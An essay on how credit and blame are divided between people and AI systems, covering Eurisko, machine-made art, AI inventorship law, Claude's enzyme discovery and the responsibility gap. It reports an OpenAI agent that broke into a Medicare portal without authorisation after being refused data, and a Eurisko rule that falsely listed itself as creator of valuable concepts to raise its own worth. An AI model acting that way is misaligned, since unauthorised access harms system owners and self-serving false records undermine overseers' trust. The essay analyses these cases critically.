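In 1981 a computer program called Eurisko designed the fleet that won a national war-game tournament in California. The program's inventor, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, later divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko". He doesn't seem to have calculated these figures, but he gave a reason for sharing the credit.

### Eurisko's fleet

The game was Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a fleet could have up to 100 ships, and designing a single ship meant weighing about 50 factors, such as armour, fuel and weapons.

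Lenat had never played the game. He gave Eurisko descriptions of 146 concepts, from Acceleration to Meson Gun, each with a number for its worth. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them and used the results to revise the concepts. Energy guns, for example, started at 500 and fell to 100 because ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them. When Eurisko found a pattern, such as smaller ships doing better, it turned the pattern into a rule for later designs. It simulated about 10,000 battles over several weeks.

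Most of the human players brought about 20 fast, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first battle, the opponent destroyed 50 of Eurisko's ships but lost 19 of its own 20. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. Eurisko derived the design from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round after the rest of its fleet was gone.

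Each morning Lenat read Eurisko's overnight results, encouraged the ideas that looked promising and removed mistakes. He says the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them. He recognised the significance of the rest, and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of Eurisko's time. He thought the important point was that "neither party could have won alone".

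If that is true, the 60/40 split is hard to explain. If a contribution is measured by what would be lost without it, Lenat and Eurisko each get 100 per cent, because the win needed both. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a method that avoids this double counting. Each contributor gets the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Whichever of Lenat and Eurisko joins first adds nothing, and the other then adds the whole win, so each gets half. Lenat must have given himself the larger share for some other reason, perhaps because he thought his part took more judgement.

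He also wrote Eurisko, which he leaves out of his explanation, so someone could argue that the program's 40 per cent is his as well. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, an online discussion, goes further and says that Lenat probably won the tournament himself, using Eurisko to run simulations that would have been tedious by hand. This is hard to rule out, since most of what is known about the division of work comes from Lenat. But if his account is accurate, Eurisko came up with the designs as well as simulating the battles.

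The 1982 tournament is some evidence that the skill was at least partly in the program. The organisers changed the rules and didn't announce the final version until about a week beforehand. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year, but that by then Eurisko had learned heuristics general enough to apply to the new game. It won again. Lenat had presumably learned something too, but the heuristics that made a quick redesign possible were stored in the program.

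The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won in 1983. Eurisko had received the title of honorary admiral, but they complained to Lenat, which was sensible because only he could decide whether to enter.

"Credit" can mean a share in explaining a success, or it can mean praise that somebody deserves. Eurisko has a good claim to the first, whether or not a program can deserve praise. It recorded such contributions in a slot on each concept for the creator's name. At first the name was always "Lenat", but later it was often that of one of Eurisko's own rules. During one run, Lenat noticed that the worth of a new rule kept rising, though all the rule did was find the most valuable concepts and enter itself as their creator.

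### A portrait and its makers

Lenat could easily correct Eurisko's false record because he could look up what the rule had done. People who hear about a machine's work usually have only someone's description of it.

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait generated by a machine-learning algorithm for $432,500, after an initial estimate of $10,000. According to a press release, "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". As MIT Sloan points out, many people, including machine-learning researchers, had contributed to the portrait, but only the art collective that selected, printed and sold it received the money.

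The sale prompted *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), a study of how people divide responsibility in such cases. It found that people differ in how human-like they think an AI system is, and that those who see it differently also allocate responsibility differently. The researchers could change how human-like a system seemed by describing it differently. When they called it an agent instead of a tool, for instance, people gave less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who developed the system.

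Giving credit to the machine need not take credit away from every person involved. If people think of the machine as the artist, its developer may seem more like the artist's teacher and its user more like a customer. If they think of it as a brush, they have little reason to praise the developer who made it.

Iyad Rahwan, one of the study's authors, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that humanising AI "leads to problems in assigning responsibility". The experiment supports this, since changing the wording doesn't change how anyone made a picture. For the same reason, a survey of who people think deserves the credit is weak evidence of who deserves it.

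People sometimes assign responsibility to things they don't regard as agents. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy asked people about drivers assisted by a warning system. Participants considered the system a mere tool whether it used AI or was purely mechanical, but they thought only the AI system shared responsibility with the driver. They also gave the AI system more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed.

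Some of this may come from the word "responsible", which people also use for causes, as when they say that ice was responsible for a crash without blaming the ice. But a mechanical warning is a cause too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people suspect that a system with AI in it worked something out.

### Authors and inventors in law

When a machine did much of the work, a court still has to name an author or inventor or decide that there is none. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested this in several countries by applying for patents on a food container and a flashing light and naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the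 same result under British law in *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023).

Neither court found that Thaler had invented the light himself. The British judges assumed that DABUS had produced the inventions, because Thaler himself said so. They added that the outcome might well have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. So whether the light had an inventor may have depended on how Thaler described DABUS's role in his application.

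Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that copyright requires a human author, largely because the rest of the Copyright Act is written for authors who can own property, have a nationality, leave heirs and die. That is good reason to think Congress didn't have machines in mind, but it has no bearing on whether the machine chose the picture's colours.

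The US Patent and Trademark Office revised its guidance on inventions made with AI in November 2025. The guidance treats AI systems as instruments that people use, like laboratory equipment or a database. A human being must still have conceived the invention, which means having had a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a better valve and the model produces a full design that she had never thought of. She may not have conceived it, and legally the model can't have. The valve might then have no legal inventor, even though it works and something must have produced the design.

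Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, by contrast, the author of a computer-generated work "shall be taken to be" the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The Act defines a computer-generated work as one that has no human author. It can still name a person as the author without contradiction because the rule only assigns the rights and does not identify who created the work. The government consulted on abolishing the rule in December 2024.

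The law separated legal authorship from the act of writing long before AI. When an employee in the United States writes a manual as part of her job, the Copyright Act normally considers her employer, which may be a company, the author, even though she wrote the sentences. Legislators can decide who should be able to sell the manual and sue people who copy it without asking who found the right words.

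### The enzyme

In science, credit depends less on ownership than on who found something first and whether they worked it out for themselves. The owner and the discoverer were different in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

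Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read an RNA molecule and make matching DNA, and told it to look for interesting new ones in public databases. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 copies of Claude spent roughly 21 hours on the search and examined more than 200,000 of the enzymes. They narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One copy noticed that, in certain viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for an enzyme sat next to a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The arrangement looked like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes.

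The enzyme was already known, so Claude's claim to credit is that it noticed the repeats and a partner gene beside them. Nobody yet knows what the system does. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists did all the laboratory experiments.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons". His group had known about the repeats for more than a year but hadn't published them. But they had used Claude throughout their work, and he had given it drafts of his dissertation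 and a manuscript about jumbotrons. He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later versions of Claude.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre admits that he can't be sure his work played any part. In October, NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* still found no established evidence that it did.

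Mestre has a strong case that his group was first. Another scientist, Seth Shipman, said Mestre had been talking to him about these systems for years, and the New York Times saw messages and figures documenting the work. But this doesn't settle whether Claude worked anything out. Charles Darwin wrote an essay on natural selection in 1844 but still hadn't published it when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same idea in 1858. Darwin was first, but the idea was also Wallace's own, because he hadn't got it from Darwin.

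If Claude had learned about the repeats from Mestre's drafts, it would be less like Wallace than like someone who had read Darwin's essay and forgotten where the idea came from. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues offer some evidence against this in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They say that records of the session show Claude examining the raw DNA and recognising the repeats as unusual, and they trace this to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. These signals could help explain how Claude noticed the pattern, but something it had learned may still have made it pay more attention to these viruses than to others.

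Mestre suspects that Claude had help because jumbotrons are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequences. One could test this by repeating the search with a model trained before he shared his drafts, or by planting an equally odd pattern in an invented genome. If Claude found the planted pattern as easily, it could make this kind of discovery, whether or not it had help with the jumbotrons.

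If that test succeeds, Claude would share the credit with the people at Anthropic who chose the family of enzymes, supplied the examples, built the software that ran the copies and did the experiments. The six authors named on the preprint are all human. Medical journals generally require human authors because an author has to answer for the accuracy of the work, and a chatbot can't. A list of authors is therefore partly a list of people to blame if the results are wrong, which is one reason it may leave out whatever had the idea.

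Because Anthropic sells Claude, it can benefit commercially from crediting Claude with a discovery, unlike a professor who modestly credits a student. Anthropic's chief executive mentioned the finding to the UN Security Council on the day it was announced. The company's interest in the claim is a reason to check it carefully, but isn't evidence that it is false.

### Less credit, but as much blame

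*Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2023) argues that someone who uses an AI system may deserve little praise for a good result and still deserve all the blame for a bad one. People earn praise for writing through the skill and effort they put into it, and a user who types one line and receives a fine essay has put in very little. But she can deserve blame just for being careless. If the essay falsely accuses a neighbour of theft and she publishes it without checking, she can't excuse herself by saying that she hardly did any work.

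The argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to AI. A man who repeats a friend's joke gets little credit for its wit, but he is still to blame for telling a cruel one at a funeral. In both cases the person chose to pass something on, and that choice can be bad even when someone else supplied all the cleverness.

It follows that a user who contributes more should get more credit. Brian Earp and colleagues tested whether people agree in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), an experiment with 1,802 participants in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants read about someone who had produced something beneficial or harmful with an ordinary language model, with a personalised model trained further on that person's earlier writing, or without AI. They generally gave the user more credit for a good result from the personalised model than from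 the ordinary one. The type of model did not significantly affect how much they blamed the user for a harmful result, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants.

Participants therefore seem to have considered where the skill came from when they gave credit, but mostly ignored it when they gave blame. This is reasonable, because if a model learned to write from a user's own essays, she deserves some of the credit for what is good in its next essay. But she has the same duty to read that essay before publishing it, no matter whose writing the model learned from.

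The same reasoning applies to Lenat, who read Eurisko's results every morning. He would have deserved some of the credit for the fleet even if he had written none of the program. If he had let it run unchecked for a month on a shared computer and it had filled the disk with useless rules, his colleagues would have blamed him.

### The responsibility gap

A user who could have checked an essay is easy to blame. It is harder to say whom to blame when a machine does something that none of the people around it could have predicted or prevented. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn will sometimes leave nobody to blame. His argument is roughly this:

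The first premise is that it is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which requires knowing how it was likely to behave.

Some machines keep learning while they are in use, and neither their makers nor their operators have that much knowledge of them or control over them.

Premise 3: The machines aren't fit to be blamed either.

Conclusion: When such a machine does harm, there may be no one whom it is fair to blame.

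Matthias doesn't think society can realistically give up these machines, so he expects it will have to live with the gap or find new ways to assign responsibility.

Premise 1 is true only if "how it was likely to behave" means something fairly general. The owner of a bad-tempered dog doesn't know whom it will bite or when, but if he lets it loose in a playground, he is to blame for the bite, because he knew enough to keep it on a lead. Similarly, an engineer who can't predict a machine's next action may still know that it sometimes does dangerous things. If she does, her ignorance of the details is no excuse, even though it counts against her claim to have thought of a clever move the machine makes.

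Matthias can reply that some harms will remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. This is true, but it also applies to machines that don't learn and to medicines. If a thoroughly tested drug kills a patient with a rare condition that no one had discovered, most people would call the death a tragedy and wouldn't look for a culprit. A learning machine feels different because it seems to have *done* something. John Danaher suggests in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people harmed by robots will want someone to punish and won't find anyone suitable. That would be a gap between what people want and what is fair. It may cause trouble, but it doesn't show that a guilty person has escaped.

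Another reply is that machines usually work under human supervision. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), compares a self-driving car or a military robot to a subordinate in a team whose human members set its goals, monitor its performance and can change or stop it. The people in charge would then be responsible much as a commander is. This weakens Premise 2 when they actually watch the machine. If it acts faster than anyone can follow, or nobody reads its records until months later, their only control may have been the choice not to start it.

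The word "responsible" also covers more than blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps, one of which is Matthias's gap in blame. People may also be unable to explain what a system did, public officials may be unable to account for it to citizens, and engineers may not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm. Closing one gap needn't close the others. A company can explain what happened, pay for the damage and change its methods even if none of its employees did anything blameworthy.

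### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in June 2026 shows how much blame can remain even when no one told a machine to do what it did. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, says the agent first failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of some internal files and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence the agent had reached patients' records.

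OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer questions at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he began with an apology. In his opening statement, quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), he said the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to".

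Kwon used that phrase in an apology, and he was right to. Someone else might have used it as an excuse, and Samuel might have used it to begin an objection, since he believed that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in. The agent chose the portal and found the weakness, so the skill involved, which Kwon called "not super sophisticated", was the agent's. But people at OpenAI had decided to run an agent without the safeguards the company's public models usually have, and to let it reach other people's computers. They could have known this was risky without knowing about the portal.

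It is even clearer who is to blame for what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to an email address for tip-offs from the public. The agent had no part in this delay. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. The agency can also be criticised for the weakness in its portal, but that weakness doesn't excuse whoever exploited it.

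None of the reports suggests that Kwon ran the agent or sent the email late. He was answering for the company, which is different from being personally to blame. The Straits Times notes that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, declined to appear. The agent could have produced a well-worded apology in seconds, but it couldn't have promised, as Kwon then did, prompt notification of any future breach, a review of tests going back to November 2025 and closer monitoring of training. An apology from someone who couldn't keep such promises would have been of little use to the inquiry.

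Criminal law left a gap. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law in getting the data, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Laws against unauthorised access normally apply to a person who knows the access is unauthorised, but the agent isn't a person, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional.

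In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says they include a duty to report such incidents and possible changes to the criminal law, and that a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

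One option is an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm. Australia has had a similar offence for bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the directors knew about the bribe. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, compared an AI system to a gun when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

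The comparison between the company and a person who is careless with a gun works better than the one between the agent and the gun, because a gun can't look for another target when the first is out of reach. But under the proposed offence, a court would ask what the company had done to prevent the break-in, and wouldn't have to decide whether the agent had intended it or could intend anything at all.
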